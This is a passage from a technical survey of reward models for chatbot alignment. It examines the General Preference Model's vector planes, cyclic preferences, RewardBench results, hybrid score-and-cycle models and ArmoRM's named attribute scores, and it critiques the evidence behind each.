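Zhang and colleagues chose the factor of 10 by trying different settings on validation data. In the code on the released model's page, *General Preference Representation Model (GPM)*, the weights are positive and add up to 1, so the log-odds lie between −10 and 10. The model is trained with the same penalty as a Bradley-Terry reward model.

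The GPM processes each answer only once, so comparing eight answers with one another takes eight passes. Some earlier models can also represent cycles, but they process answers in pairs and need 28 passes for the same comparison. Swapping the two answers in a pair can also change which one these models rate higher, whereas in the GPM it only reverses the sign of the log-odds.

### Answers on a circle

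With one plane, every answer is a point on a circle of radius 1, and the weight is always 1. The formula becomes

log-odds that A beats B = 10 × sin(angle from A to B)

An angle of 5° gives log-odds of 0.87, or a 70% chance that A wins. If C is another 5° on, A's log-odds against C are 1.74, almost exactly twice as large, so on a short arc the angle behaves like a Bradley-Terry score. Beyond 90° A's advantage shrinks, and beyond 180° B becomes the favourite.

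Zhang and colleagues derive the Bradley-Terry model as in the blade-chest case, by giving every answer the same second coordinate. This is exact, but it puts the answers on a straight line. Unit-length vectors in one plane lie on a circle, so a one-plane model that uses them can only approximate Bradley-Terry. A second plane makes an exact match possible by holding each vector's remaining length. It adds nothing to the log-odds if all answers point in the same direction in that plane.

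The circle also limits which cycles the model can represent. Three answers that beat one another in a cycle by equal margins must be 120° apart, which gives log-odds of 8.66, so each answer beats the next 99.98% of the time. The model needs a second plane to represent a game of rock-paper-scissors in which each winning move succeeds only 70% of the time.

The GPM has no separate strength score, so its planes have to represent both the ranking and any cycles. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) describes a later model that represents them separately.

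### Results on RewardBench

RewardBench is a set of questions, each with a better and a worse answer. A model's score is the percentage of questions for which it picks the better answer. Zhang and colleagues trained both kinds of model on about 80,000 comparisons, starting from two language models, Gemma (2 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion). The table shows averages over the benchmark's four sections.

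| Model | Coordinates | Gemma, 2 billion | Llama, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 1 | 74.85 | 90.56 |
| GPM | 2 | 80.33 | 91.37 |
| GPM | 4 | 80.43 | 91.60 |
| GPM | 6 | 82.29 | 91.86 |
| GPM | 8 | 81.00 | 91.90 |

The largest gains were 7.44 points for Gemma, with six coordinates, and 1.34 points for Llama, with eight. They came mainly from the two sections on conversation. On safety, the best GPM for each language model did slightly worse than Bradley-Terry.

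Two coordinates give most of the improvement, 5.48 of the 7.44 points and 0.81 of the 1.34. But because their length is fixed, they describe each answer with one number, the angle. A Bradley-Terry model also uses one number per answer, so this part of the gain can't come from describing answers in more detail. It also doesn't require cycles, because a question with only one pair of answers can't contain one. The cap on the log-odds or the factor of 10, which Zhang and colleagues tuned for the GPM, may have helped. Comparing the GPM with a Bradley-Terry model that has the same cap and a tuned factor would show how much of the gain is due to planes.

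The released code also makes it possible to estimate how much the scores vary by chance. In that code, a single weight is always 1, so a one-plane model with question-dependent weights is the same as one without them. Zhang and colleagues trained both versions, each with and without unit length. Within these four matched pairs, the averages differ by 0.06 and 0.82 points for Gemma and by 0.29 and 0.76 for Llama. If the experiments used the released code, these differences reflect only variation between training runs. The 7-point gain for Gemma is much larger than these differences, but the gain for Llama is not, and the differences between four, six and eight coordinates for Llama are smaller. Three of the 16 Llama variants scored below Bradley-Terry.

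The largest reported margin also rose from 5.6% in *General Preference Modeling with Preference Representations for Aligning Language Models* (2024) to 9.1% in Zhang and colleagues' 2025 workshop version of the paper.

### Cycles built from ratings

Zhang and colleagues tested the model on cycles they built from UltraFeedback, a dataset in which each chatbot answer has separate ratings for instruction following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. They looked for three answers to the same question that formed a loop when different ratings decided different pairs. In their example, A is more honest than B, B is more helpful than C, and C is more honest than A, so they recorded A as preferred to B, B to C and C to A.

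The table shows the percentage of preferences each model predicted correctly in the four resulting datasets.

| Criteria used | Bradley-Terry | GPM |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty, truthfulness, helpfulness | 62.4 | 100 |
| Instruction following, truthfulness, helpfulness | 61.6 | 100 |
| Instruction following, honesty, helpfulness | 50.0 | 100 |
| Instruction following, honesty, truthfulness | 62.9 | 100 |

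When people's preferences among three answers form a cycle, a model that gives each answer a single score, such as Bradley-Terry, can get at most two of the three pairs right. Its highest possible accuracy on these cycles is therefore about 67%. Zhang and colleagues compare the Bradley-Terry model to random guessing, but three of its four results are close to that maximum.

The GPM's perfect scores show that it can represent these cycles, but are weaker evidence that it can recognise cycles in new answers. Each dataset has only 216 to 363 examples, and training went through them 50 times. The test pairs differed from the training pairs but came from the same dataset, so the same answers could have appeared in both. A test on new questions would show whether the model had learned a general rule or only the positions of particular answers.

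The test provides even less evidence about whether people have cyclic preferences. UltraFeedback's ratings came from an AI model, and the cycle in the example exists only because the criterion changes from one pair to the next. Judged by honesty alone, the answers rank C, A, B. Changing the criterion has the same effect as when Ann, Ben and Cara each judged a different pair.

In an appendix, Zhang and colleagues give two examples that are supposed to show cycles without a change of criteria. In the first, three answers describe the history of an arts centre in Mississippi, and A supposedly beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Their ratings are:

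| | Instruction following | Honesty | Truthfulness | Helpfulness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 14 |
| B | 3 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 13 |
| C | 5 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 17 |

Counting the criteria on which each answer is better, as May's students may have done, doesn't produce this cycle. C is better than B on three of the four criteria, and better than A on two of the three where they differ. A and B are tied. C also has the highest total. To complete the cycle, Zhang and colleagues suggest that some evaluators prefer B to C because B discusses the right institution, while others prefer C to A because C is more thorough. That would at most be a disagreement between people, and each person could still have a consistent ranking. In the second example, the cycle requires A to beat B, although B is rated higher on three of the four criteria.

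### Do the planes stand for helpfulness or style?

Zhang and colleagues write that each plane can represent a different aspect of people's preferences, such as an answer's helpfulness, correctness or style. They call this automatic subspace discovery. The GPM is meant to find these qualities from ordinary choices between two answers, without the separate ratings for each named quality that other reward models need.

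The paper, including its appendices, contains no experiment that compares a plane with a measure of any of these qualities. One figure plots the vectors the model learned for artificial cycles of three, four and five items. Conference slides by Zhang and colleagues add similar pictures for rock-paper-scissors and a simple ranking. These pictures show how one plane represents a cycle or a ranking, but they don't show what a plane stands for when the items are real answers.

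There is also reason to doubt that choices would reveal these particular qualities. Fixed weights combine several qualities into one score, as they did for the reader who always counted honesty twice as much as kindness. Letting the weights depend on the question changes little, because people only compare answers to the same question. Suppose correctness counts twice as much as style in a history question and half as much in a request for a poem. Each answer still gets a single score for its question. A Bradley-Terry reward model also takes the question as input, so it can represent both cases without any planes.

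A GPM could still use one plane for each quality, but it could also represent the same preferences without separating the qualities. In the example below, all weights are 1. In the first fit, the first coordinate is each answer's helpfulness in one plane and its accuracy in another, and the second coordinate is always 0.5 in both. A third plane brings each vector's length to 1 and contributes nothing to the preferences. The second fit replaces the points p and q in the first two planes with (p + q)/√2 and (p − q)/√2, which keeps every vector's length at 1.

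| | First fit: helpfulness plane | First fit: accuracy plane | Second fit: plane 1 | Second fit: plane 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | (0.4, 0.5) | (0, 0.5) | (0.28, 0.71) | (0.28, 0) |
| Answer B | (0, 0.5) | (0.1, 0.5) | (0.07, 0.71) | (−0.07, 0) |
| A's advantage | 0.20 | −0.05 | 0.15 | 0 |

Both fits give A log-odds of 10 × 0.15 = 1.5, or an 82% chance of being preferred. The first fit appears to show that A is more helpful and B more accurate. In the second, plane 1 contains only the total of the two qualities, and plane 2 has no effect. The same change of coordinates works for any number of answers, so more comparisons would not favour one fit over the other.

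### Training a chatbot on separate planes

A follow-up method depends on this choice. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (Umer, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) uses a GPM with three planes to train a chatbot. It describes the planes as roughly helpfulness against verbosity, factual accuracy against fluency, and safety against directness, but reports no experiment that supports these names. It also sets all the weights to 1, which lets the planes mix as in the example.

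For each question, the chatbot writes eight answers. In each plane, the program calculates every answer's average advantage over the others, then rescales the advantages so that all planes have the same spread. It adds up each answer's rescaled advantages and trains the chatbot to produce more answers like those with high totals. The rescaling is meant to stop the chatbot from improving on one quality at the expense of the rest.

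But the rescaling also makes the totals depend on which equivalent fit the program uses, so two models that predict the same human preferences can produce different chatbots. If A and B were the only answers, the first fit would give A +1 for helpfulness and −1 for accuracy. A's total would be 0, so training would favour neither answer. The second fit would give A +1 in plane 1 and 0 in plane 2, so training would favour A.

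The method nevertheless performed well on AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 Turbo judges a chatbot's answers against its own. After an adjustment for length, the chatbot won 56.5% of comparisons with three planes and 44.2% with one. A chatbot trained in a similar way with a Bradley-Terry reward model won 41.9%. When Umer and colleagues rescaled the three planes together instead of separately, the three-plane figure fell to 52.3%. These results suggest that splitting the score into parts is useful, but they don't show that the parts match the named qualities. A researcher could test whether the particular planes matter by mixing them at random, in a way that leaves all predicted preferences unchanged, and repeating the training. If the new chatbots did just as well, the improvement would not depend on the planes matching the named qualities.

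Length could also be mistaken for a quality such as helpfulness. Zhang and colleagues trained chatbots with their own method, which combines the planes into one score. In the third round with the 8-billion-parameter models, answers averaged 3,249 tokens (words or pieces of words) with the GPM and 1,969 with Bradley-Terry. The GPM chatbot had a higher win rate on AlpacaEval, 41.5% against 38.6%, but a lower one after adjusting for length, 39.0% against 40.4%. GPM chatbots had the lower adjusted rate in ten of the twelve comparisons with Bradley-Terry. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the vectors may capture the value of comprehensive answers. The vectors might also just track length, and the experiments don't separate these explanations.

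### What unit length and unequal weights determine

The original GPM has different weights for different planes, which removes some of this freedom. In the example, mixing the two planes worked because their weights were equal. Let P and Q be A's advantages in the two planes. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the total is 0.7P + 0.3Q before mixing and 0.5P + 0.5Q + 0.2R after, where R contains products of coordinates from different planes. The predictions generally change, so mixing no longer gives an equivalent fit.

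Unequal weights only help when combined with unit length. Without unit length, we could multiply the coordinates in each plane by the square root of its weight and set all the weights to 1. The planes could then mix as freely as in the blade-chest model.

To see what remains free under both conditions, suppose we multiply every vector by a matrix S. Keeping all lengths at 1 requires SᵀS = I, provided there are enough varied answers. Keeping all predictions the same requires SᵀΛS = Λ, where Λ is the skew-symmetric matrix that contains the planes and their weights. Together, these conditions give

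ΛS = SΛ

Applying Λ twice multiplies every vector in a plane with weight λ by −λ². S must preserve this scaling, so it can't move a vector into a plane with a different weight. Within a plane, S can only rotate the vectors, which leaves one free angle per plane.

| Planes | Blade-chest, no restrictions | Unit length, equal weights | Unit length, unequal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | – |
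| 3 | 21 | 9 | 3 |
| 4 | 36 | 16 | 4 |

The last column depends on two assumptions. One is that there are enough answers to the same question for unit length to rule out stretching. With three planes, 21 sufficiently varied answers are enough, because SᵀS is a symmetric six-by-six table with 21 separate entries, and each answer provides one condition on them. Most training questions have far fewer answers.

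Unequal weights determine the planes only if representing the table of preferences requires all of them. If helpfulness and accuracy simply add up, one plane is enough. The model can then put the weighted total in one plane and have all answers point in the same direction in the others, so weights of 0.7 and 0.3 would not show that the first plane is helpfulness and the second accuracy.

### Does a plane mean the same for every question?

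Even when the planes for each question are fixed, the preferences don't determine which plane for one question corresponds to which plane for another. Suppose plane 1 represents accuracy and plane 2 represents style for all questions. If we swap the two planes and their weights only for requests for poems, no prediction changes, because nobody compares a poem with a history answer. Sorting the planes by weight would not solve this, because the plane with the largest weight might reflect accuracy for history questions and style for poems.

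The network may use its planes more consistently than the data require, because the same small layer produces the coordinates for all questions. If the hidden states stayed fixed, any change of coordinates would have to apply to every question at once. If the weights also varied with the question, two planes with equal weights for one question would probably have unequal weights for another, which would prevent them from mixing. But training also changes the hidden states, which contain information about the question, so a flexible enough language model could arrange them differently for poems and for history. Finding out whether it does would require examining the trained network, because even perfect knowledge of people's preferences would not be enough.

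A plane can also be unique without being meaningful, just as each place on Earth has one longitude only because people agreed to measure it from Greenwich. Zhang and colleagues introduced unit length to keep training stable and the scores bounded, not because of anything they knew about answers. Removing unit length, the question-dependent weights or both made little difference to accuracy on RewardBench, where the 16 Gemma variants scored between 80.2% and 82.3% and the 16 Llama variants between 90.2% and 91.9%. A different rule could therefore select different planes and predict preferences about as well.

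### An experiment that would test the names

In *Probing Preference Representations*, Wang, Huo and colleagues (2026) looked for named qualities inside two released GPMs. They froze each model and trained a simple classifier on its hidden state to predict labels such as correct or incorrect. Across six qualities, the classifier averaged 79.6% accuracy on the Llama version of the GPM, compared with 75.2% on the Llama model it started from. The largest improvement was on harmlessness, from 80.4% to 90.9%.

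This shows that the hidden state contains information about such qualities, but not that the planes do. The hidden state is much larger than the vector, so information can be present in it without reaching any plane. The results also don't depend on having planes, since the Gemma version of the GPM averaged 74.6% and RM-Gemma-2B, a reward model that gives each answer a single score, averaged 74.4%. Some of the scores may mostly reflect how common a label is. Five models scored exactly 90.9% on complexity, which would happen if the classifier gave every answer the most frequent label.

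A direct test could apply this approach to the planes. It would need several answers to each question, with separate ratings for accuracy, helpfulness, style and length that were not used to train the model. For each pair of answers, a researcher would calculate one answer's advantage over the other in each plane and check whether it predicts which has the higher accuracy rating. The advantage is a better measure than the coordinates because rotating a plane's axes changes the coordinates but not the advantage.

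The researcher would name each plane using half of the questions, then test the name on the other half, including different kinds of questions. An accuracy plane should predict accuracy better than the other planes do, and better than it predicts helpfulness or style, even among answers of equal length. It should also outperform random mixtures of the planes, because any plane related to overall quality will predict accuracy to some extent. If only a combination of planes predicted accuracy well, the model would contain information about accuracy but would not have separated it into its own plane.

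Retraining the model from several random starting points would test whether the accuracy plane is stable. Inserting false statements into answers while changing nothing else should then change that plane's contribution much more than the other planes' contributions. The accuracy plane should also have more weight for questions where errors matter more to people, such as medical questions, than for requests for a poem.

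## A 2026 model with separate parts for ranking and cycles

The Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model adds an ordinary score for each answer to the General Preference Model, so that the score can represent the ranking and the planes can represent the cycles. Yucong Huang and colleagues at the Harbin Institute of Technology in Shenzhen introduced it in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*. In their tests, it did slightly better than a single score or vectors alone, but their own check showed that the vectors represented part of the ranking.

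### The hybrid formula

The hybrid keeps the General Preference Model's unit-length vectors and question-dependent plane weights, and adds a small layer that produces a score r for each answer. Leaving out constant scaling factors,

log-odds that A beats B = r(A) − r(B) + λ1 × (x1·y2 − x2·y1) + λ2 × (x3·y4 − x4·y3) + …

The program limits scores to a fixed range to keep training stable. The formula is the same as in multidimensional Elo, but the network computes the numbers from text, so the model can compare answers it has never seen.

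Huang and colleagues illustrate the idea with the board game Stratego. Higher-ranking pieces capture lower-ranking ones, but three pieces also form a cycle: the marshal captures the miner, the miner removes the mine and the mine destroys the marshal. They suggest that preferences between chatbot answers are similar, with qualities such as safety and truthfulness forming a ranking while brevity and style produce cycles. They did not test whether the score tracks safety or the planes track style.

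### One answer that beats a whole cycle

The paper's main argument for adding a score is that a single plane can't represent an answer D that beats every member of a cycle. The members of the cycle surround the origin, but D can only beat answers within the half-turn after its position.

With two planes it is possible, even if all vectors have length 1. For a cycle of three answers:

| | Plane 1 | Plane 2 |
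|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 120° apart, 0.71 from the origin | All at (0.71, 0) |
| D | At the origin | (0, −1) |

With weights of 1, each member of the cycle has an advantage of 0.43 over the next, all of it from plane 1. D has an advantage of 0.71 over each of them, all of it from plane 2. Spacing more answers evenly around plane 1 gives a longer cycle, and D still beats every answer in it.

Huang and colleagues also claim that for any fixed number of planes, there is some cycle for which the model can't include an answer D that beats every member. Their proof shows this only for one arrangement of the vectors, in which each member of the cycle has the same position in every plane. The model can also fit the same preferences by putting the whole cycle in one plane, further from the origin, which leaves the other planes free for D.

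A model with a fixed number of planes and no score can't always match exact odds when an answer D beats every member of a cycle. Suppose each member's advantages and disadvantages against the others cancel out, and representing the odds among them takes every available plane. The members' vectors must then average zero, so D's advantages over them also average zero, and D can't beat them all. With two planes, this can happen only if the cycle has at least five answers. Adding a third plane or a score solves the problem, and a score takes only one extra number per answer instead of the plane's two.

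The researchers tested this case by building cycles from UltraFeedback's ratings, as Zhang and colleagues had done, and adding a fourth answer with higher ratings than the other three. Accuracy first rose from about 50% to 75% as the models learned to recognise the best answer, then towards 100% as they learned the cycle. The hybrid completed the first stage faster than a vector model with two planes and reached a higher final accuracy. Two planes are enough to represent these preferences, so the difference reflects how easily each model learns them. The cycles were artificial, as in Zhang and colleagues' test, so they are not evidence about people's real preferences.

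### Small gains on RewardBench 2

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to the benchmark used for the General Preference Model. It has 1,865 questions in six areas. In five of them, a model has to pick the one right answer out of four. The sixth, Ties, has questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow", and a model should rate every right answer above every wrong one.

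Huang and colleagues trained all the models themselves, on the same 80,000 comparisons. The table shows the average over the six areas.

| Model | Numbers per answer | Gemma, 2 billion | Llama, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 1 | 55.93 | 70.10 |
| Vectors, one plane | 2 | 55.32 | 70.08 |
| Vectors, two planes | 4 | 56.40 | 69.69 |
| Hybrid, one plane | 3 | 57.63 | 70.95 |
| Hybrid, two planes | 5 | 57.12 | 70.67 |

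With Llama, the best hybrid leads the single score by 0.85 points. Converted from percentages to question counts, the results show that the hybrid got 18 more questions right on factual accuracy and 19 more on staying on topic, but eight fewer in mathematics. It got one more right in each of the other three areas, including Ties. Huang and colleagues cite Ties as evidence that the hybrid handles complex preferences better, but its lead there is one question out of 102 with Llama and two with Gemma.

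The choice of test questions alone gives each Llama average a standard error of about 1.2 points. The standard error of the gap between two models is harder to estimate because both answer the same questions. If exactly one of the two models were right on a tenth of the questions in each area, it would be about 0.9 points, roughly the size of the gap. The average also gives small areas as much weight as large ones. If every question counted equally, the hybrid would lead by 32 questions, or 1.7 points, which is harder to attribute to chance.

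Training runs also vary, and the paper reports no repeated runs. However, the researchers did retrain the hybrid without some of its components, such as unit length or the limit on scores:

| | Gemma, one plane | Gemma, two planes | Llama, one plane | Llama, two planes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full hybrid | 57.63 | 57.12 | 70.95 | 70.67 |
| Same plane weights for all questions | 56.49 | 56.76 | 70.55 | 71.04 |
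| No limit on scores | 57.11 | 57.24 | 70.61 | 70.48 |
| No unit length | 56.84 | 56.78 | 69.98 | 71.25 |

Three of the 12 reduced versions beat the full model. Removing unit length lowered performance by 0.97 points with one Llama model and raised it by 0.58 with the other, so the individual differences aren't reliable. But 15 of the 16 hybrids beat every model that used the same language model without the extra score. This consistency is better evidence of a small advantage than any single gap, although each hybrid was compared with only three such models.

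Even a real advantage might have nothing to do with cycles, because a ranking can represent the correct preferences for every question. Outside Ties, each question has one right answer and three wrong ones, and in Ties the right answers only have to beat the wrong ones.

Training differences can also matter much more than the extra score. Malik and colleagues trained a single-score model from the same version of Llama, with different settings and data, and it averaged 72.8. Another single-score model from the same Llama family, described in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), averaged 84.1.

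The new experiments also cast doubt on the General Preference Model's largest reported gain. On the original RewardBench, Zhang and colleagues' one-plane Gemma model scored 5.48 points higher than the single-score model. In the new experiments, the lead was only 1.23 points, because the single-score model's average rose by almost five points while the vector model's hardly changed. Huang and colleagues used the factor of 10 for every model, including Bradley-Terry. Other settings may have differed too, but most of the original gain seems to have come from a weak baseline.

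### The vectors don't average zero

As in multidimensional Elo, the planes contain no ranking if the vectors of all answers to a question average to zero. The training doesn't require this, and unit-length vectors can all point the same way. Huang and colleagues assume that unit-length vectors spread evenly in every direction, which would make the average zero.

When they checked the one-plane hybrid trained from Gemma, the vectors averaged about (0.13, −0.51). They acknowledge that the vector part may therefore capture some of the ranking. As with the off-centre points in the Go section, the shift adds a score to each answer. For an answer at (x1, x2), that hidden score is its advantage over the average vector:

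hidden score = −0.51·x1 − 0.13·x2

We can repair this after training by subtracting the average from every vector and adding the hidden score to r. Here is the result for three possible answers, with a plane weight of 1:

| | Original point | Hidden score | Recentred point |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (−1, 0) | 0.51 | (−1.13, 0.51) |
| B | (1, 0) | −0.51 | (0.87, 0.51) |
| C | (0, −1) | 0.13 | (−0.13, −0.49) |

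In the original plane, A has an advantage of 1 over C. After recentring, 0.38 of that advantage comes from the scores and 0.62 from the plane, so the prediction is the same. A and B are even in the original plane, but A does better against the average answer. Recentring gives A a lead of 1.02 in the scores and B an equal lead in the plane, so they are still even. The recentred vectors no longer have length 1, but that doesn't matter once training is over.

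The hidden ranking could be large. If the answers to one question were spread around the circle like the whole set, ranking would account for at least 28% of the squared advantages in the plane. This minimum is the squared length of the average vector, 0.13² + 0.51². If the answers clustered smoothly around one direction, the share would be about half.

The score r can't represent a cycle, so it contributes only to the ranking, but it doesn't fully determine the ranking. The answer with the highest r may not have the best average result once we add the hidden scores. The vector part isn't purely cyclic, so its size doesn't measure how cyclic people's preferences are.

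The repair has to average the vectors separately for each question, because people compare answers to the same question. The average over the whole dataset could be zero even if the vectors for history questions were off centre in one direction and those for poems in the other. If a question has only two answers, recentring moves their whole difference into the scores, since two answers can't form a cycle. With more answers, the division between scores and cycles still depends on which answers are in the set, just as extra copies of paper changed the ratings in rock-paper-scissors.

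### Training a chatbot with the two parts

The division also affects how Huang and colleagues train chatbots. In each of three rounds, the chatbot writes five answers to each question and learns to favour those that the preference model expects to win. The score and the vectors have different weights in each round:

| Round | Score | Vectors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.71 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 1.58 | 0.42 |

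The idea is to teach general quality first and finer distinctions later. With the Llama preference model, this schedule gave a length-adjusted win rate of 41.9% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 40.6% when both parts always had a weight of 1. Swapping the two columns lowered it to 38.7%. So the best result came from a schedule that kept the vectors below half their normal weight, which is weak evidence that the cyclic part improves chatbots. A control that used only the score, with the same weights, would show whether the vectors helped.

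The first round ignores the vectors, and so ignores any ranking they contain. Recentring would restore that ranking, so it could change the resulting chatbot without changing any predicted preference. This would be easy to test by subtracting the average of the five answers' vectors for each question.

### How cyclic are people's votes?

In *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, Xing (2026) measured the cyclic part of human votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous chatbots. Xing excluded ties, then pairs with fewer than 100 remaining votes, which left 15,001 votes on 32 chatbots. The cyclic part made up 4.2% of the squared log-odds, with each pair weighted by its number of votes. To see how much of this could be chance, Xing simulated the votes 2,000 times from a Bradley-Terry model, and the cyclic part averaged 2.5%. In such simulations, 0.8% would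 be expected to reach 4.2%.

The excess is therefore probably real, but it is small. After correcting for chance, Xing estimates that the best single scores lose 0.0013 bits of information per vote. For evenly matched chatbots, that corresponds to a typical error of about two percentage points in the win probability. Counting each tie as half a win for each chatbot weakened the evidence (p = 0.06).

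A cyclic part this small does not necessarily produce actual cycles. *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (2026) notes that cycles occur when the cyclic part dominates the ranking part. In another sample of Arena votes, *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) found that GPT-4 beat every other selected chatbot, although the votes violated stricter forms of transitivity.

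Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, found one source of such violations in 1.8 million Arena votes. Single scores underestimate how often the better of two related chatbots wins. Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its decisive votes against the smaller Llama 3 8B, but their results against other chatbots implied only 60.3%. Between versions of the same chatbot, the log-odds of winning were 1.37 times as large as the scores predicted.

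This effect produces a cyclic part without creating any cycles. Suppose a new version of a chatbot has a score of 1, the old version 0.5 and an unrelated chatbot 0. The new version's log-odds against the old one are 1.37 × 0.5 = 0.69, while the log-odds in the other two matchups equal the score differences. The log-odds of new over old, old over unrelated and unrelated over new then sum to 0.69 + 0.5 − 1 = 0.19 instead of zero, but the chatbot with the higher score is still the favourite in every matchup.

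Bakshi and colleagues also tried a vector model like the General Preference Model. It reduced the average loss on held-out votes by at most 0.02%, and it did worse than single scores on pairs of chatbots that were absent from the training data. A six-number correction based on which chatbots were related did better, mostly because it predicted ties more accurately.

These figures describe whole chatbots, with votes pooled across many people and questions. For a reward model, the relevant cycles are those among answers to the same question, and these could be more or less common. Pooling can create cycles, as it did with Ann, Ben and Cara, but it can also average out cycles that differ from question to question.

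*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions, a cycle among the answers to a question becomes almost certain as the number of answers grows. The cyclic part can still be small, because a single cycle among thousands of triples satisfies the theorem.

### Cycles in AI judges' choices

AI models now supply many of the comparisons that developers use, and researchers can ask them to judge every pair of answers. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025), GPT-4o's judgments on Nectar, a dataset of chatbot answers, violated transitivity in 2.0% of triples, while coin tosses would produce cycles in 25%. GPT-4o was more consistent than the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. Asking judges to write out their reasoning first made them more accurate but produced more violations, so fewer cycles don't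 always mean better judgments.

*Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) reviews earlier work and likewise concludes that violations are common and that weaker judges produce more of them. But rates from different studies are hard to compare. *TrustJudge* (2025) counts a triple as circular even if the judge prefers A to B and B to C but calls A and C a tie. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) measures the percentage of instructions on which a judge's verdicts about three chatbots are inconsistent.

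Some of these cycles come from the order in which the answers are shown rather than their content. A judge that always picks the first answer will prefer A to B, B to C and C to A if each pair is shown in that order. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) found that models with a strong bias towards one position were more likely to have cyclic choices. Across 20 models, more capable ones had fewer cycles (a correlation of −0.67, or −0.60 without the six most biased models). Cycles can also come from pooling a model's repeated choices. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) describes a method for recovering several consistent rankings from choices that look cyclic when combined.

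Developers may remove cycles from the data before training. *Skywork-Reward-V2* corrected labels, or gave less weight to them, when they formed cycles that contradicted a reward model based on human judgments. A hybrid model trained on such data would have fewer cycles to learn from, whatever people's actual preferences were.

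## Reward models that use named attributes or differences between raters

People's choices between chatbot answers don't record their reasons, but researchers can use other information to give a model's dimensions a meaning. They can train the model on ratings of named attributes, track who made each choice, or assume that two answers usually differ in only a few ways. Ratings determine which attribute each dimension is supposed to represent, but the dimension may still track something else, such as length. Researchers can use differences between people to identify the dimensions behind judgments of similarity, but not those behind ordinary preferences. Sparse methods, which assume that answers differ in few ways, find features that people can easily describe, but they learn these features from how answers differ, not from what people prefer.

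Most of the dimensions in this section are ordinary scales that run from less to more, not planes.

### Nineteen named scores

In *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) trained a reward model called ArmoRM on ratings of 19 attributes from eight datasets. The attributes include helpfulness, correctness, honesty, safety and verbosity. Ratings contain more information than choices because they also show how much better one answer is than another. If we record only which answer won, a pair rated 5 and 1 looks the same as a pair rated 3 and 2.

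The researchers started from a Bradley-Terry reward model with 8 billion parameters and left it unchanged. They added a layer that turns its hidden state into 19 attribute scores, and fitted this layer to the ratings by least squares. A second small network reads only the question and gives each attribute a weight. The weights are never negative, and they add up to 1. The network might give safety a large weight for a question about a dangerous subject, and almost none for a maths question. An answer's final score is the weighted sum of its attribute scores, so the model can't represent a cycle among answers to the same question.

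The ratings rule out equivalent fits for the 19 scores. If the honesty and safety scores were replaced with their sum and difference, for example, the new scores would no longer match the ratings. Least squares also has a single best solution unless some of the inputs are redundant, so refitting the layer to the same data would give the same scores. ArmoRM therefore passes the identifiability test, and it passes the stability test as long as the underlying model and the data stay the same.

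The weights are less certain than the scores. If the scores for honesty and truthfulness were always equal, weights of 0.4 and 0 would give the same totals as weights of 0.2 and 0.2. So an analyst could know an answer's honesty score exactly and still not know how much honesty contributed to its win.

### Honesty or length?

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that most of the 19 scores are highly correlated with verbosity. To correct for this, they subtract a multiple of the verbosity score from each of the others, choosing the multiple so that the adjusted score is uncorrelated with verbosity across the answers in UltraFeedback.

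In a simplified example, both scores are measured in standard deviations and their correlation is 0.6, so the right multiple is 0.6.

| | Honesty | Verbosity | Corrected honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Answer B | 1.2 | 1.5 | 0.3 |

The correction ranks A above B. This is an improvement if B got its high honesty score by being long, but if B is longer because it includes honest statements of uncertainty, the correction removes credit that B deserved. The correlation alone is not enough to tell which is the case.

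A correlation that is zero across a whole dataset can also be positive on some questions and negative on others. A correction based on one dataset may not suit another. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) measures how strongly people's choices favour wordier answers, with zero meaning no preference. The preference is 0.34 in the MultiPref dataset, 0.26 in PRISM and 0.16 in general arena data.

ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for the Bradley-Terry model it started from. Its accuracy rose from 65.1% to 76.8% on difficult conversations and from 86.4% to 97.3% on reasoning. The network that sets the weights also learned from ten datasets of preferences, so the named attributes may not account for all of the improvement. RewardBench also tests only the final score, so these results don't show that the honesty score measures honesty.

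Other researchers have nevertheless used the separate scores as measures of the named attributes. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) trained chatbots on pairs of ArmoRM's scores and judged the results on five scores, three of which were not used in training. These scores came from ArmoRM's first stage, before the correction for verbosity. A chatbot that had only learned to write longer answers could therefore have scored higher on attributes it was not trained on.

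*reward-lens* (2026) examines the inside of such models using pairs of answers that differ in a quality such as helpfulness or correctness. It records how far through the network the gap between the two answers' scores first reaches half its final size. In a single-score model from the Skywork family, this happened about 90% of the way through for every quality. In ArmoRM it happened earlier on average and varied much more from pair to pair. The paper attributes the difference to ArmoRM's separate attributes and question-dependent weights. But ArmoRM's underlying model came from a single-score reward model and stayed frozen while the attributes were learned, so learning them can't have changed what its layers compute. The depth at which a score appears also doesn't show what the score measures.

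None of these experiments compares ArmoRM's honesty score with an independent measurement, or tests whether the score falls when an answer becomes less honest. Fact-checkers' judgments would be a better comparison than another set of ratings like UltraFeedback's, because the AI model that produced UltraFeedback's ratings may itself be biased towards long answers.

### Helpful and harmless, or their sum and difference

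Instead of collecting ratings, a researcher could record who made each choice. Suppose every answer has a score for helpfulness, h, and one for harmlessness, s, and each person weights the two differently:

log-odds that a person prefers A to B = w1 × (h(A) − h(B)) + w2 × (s(A) − s(B))

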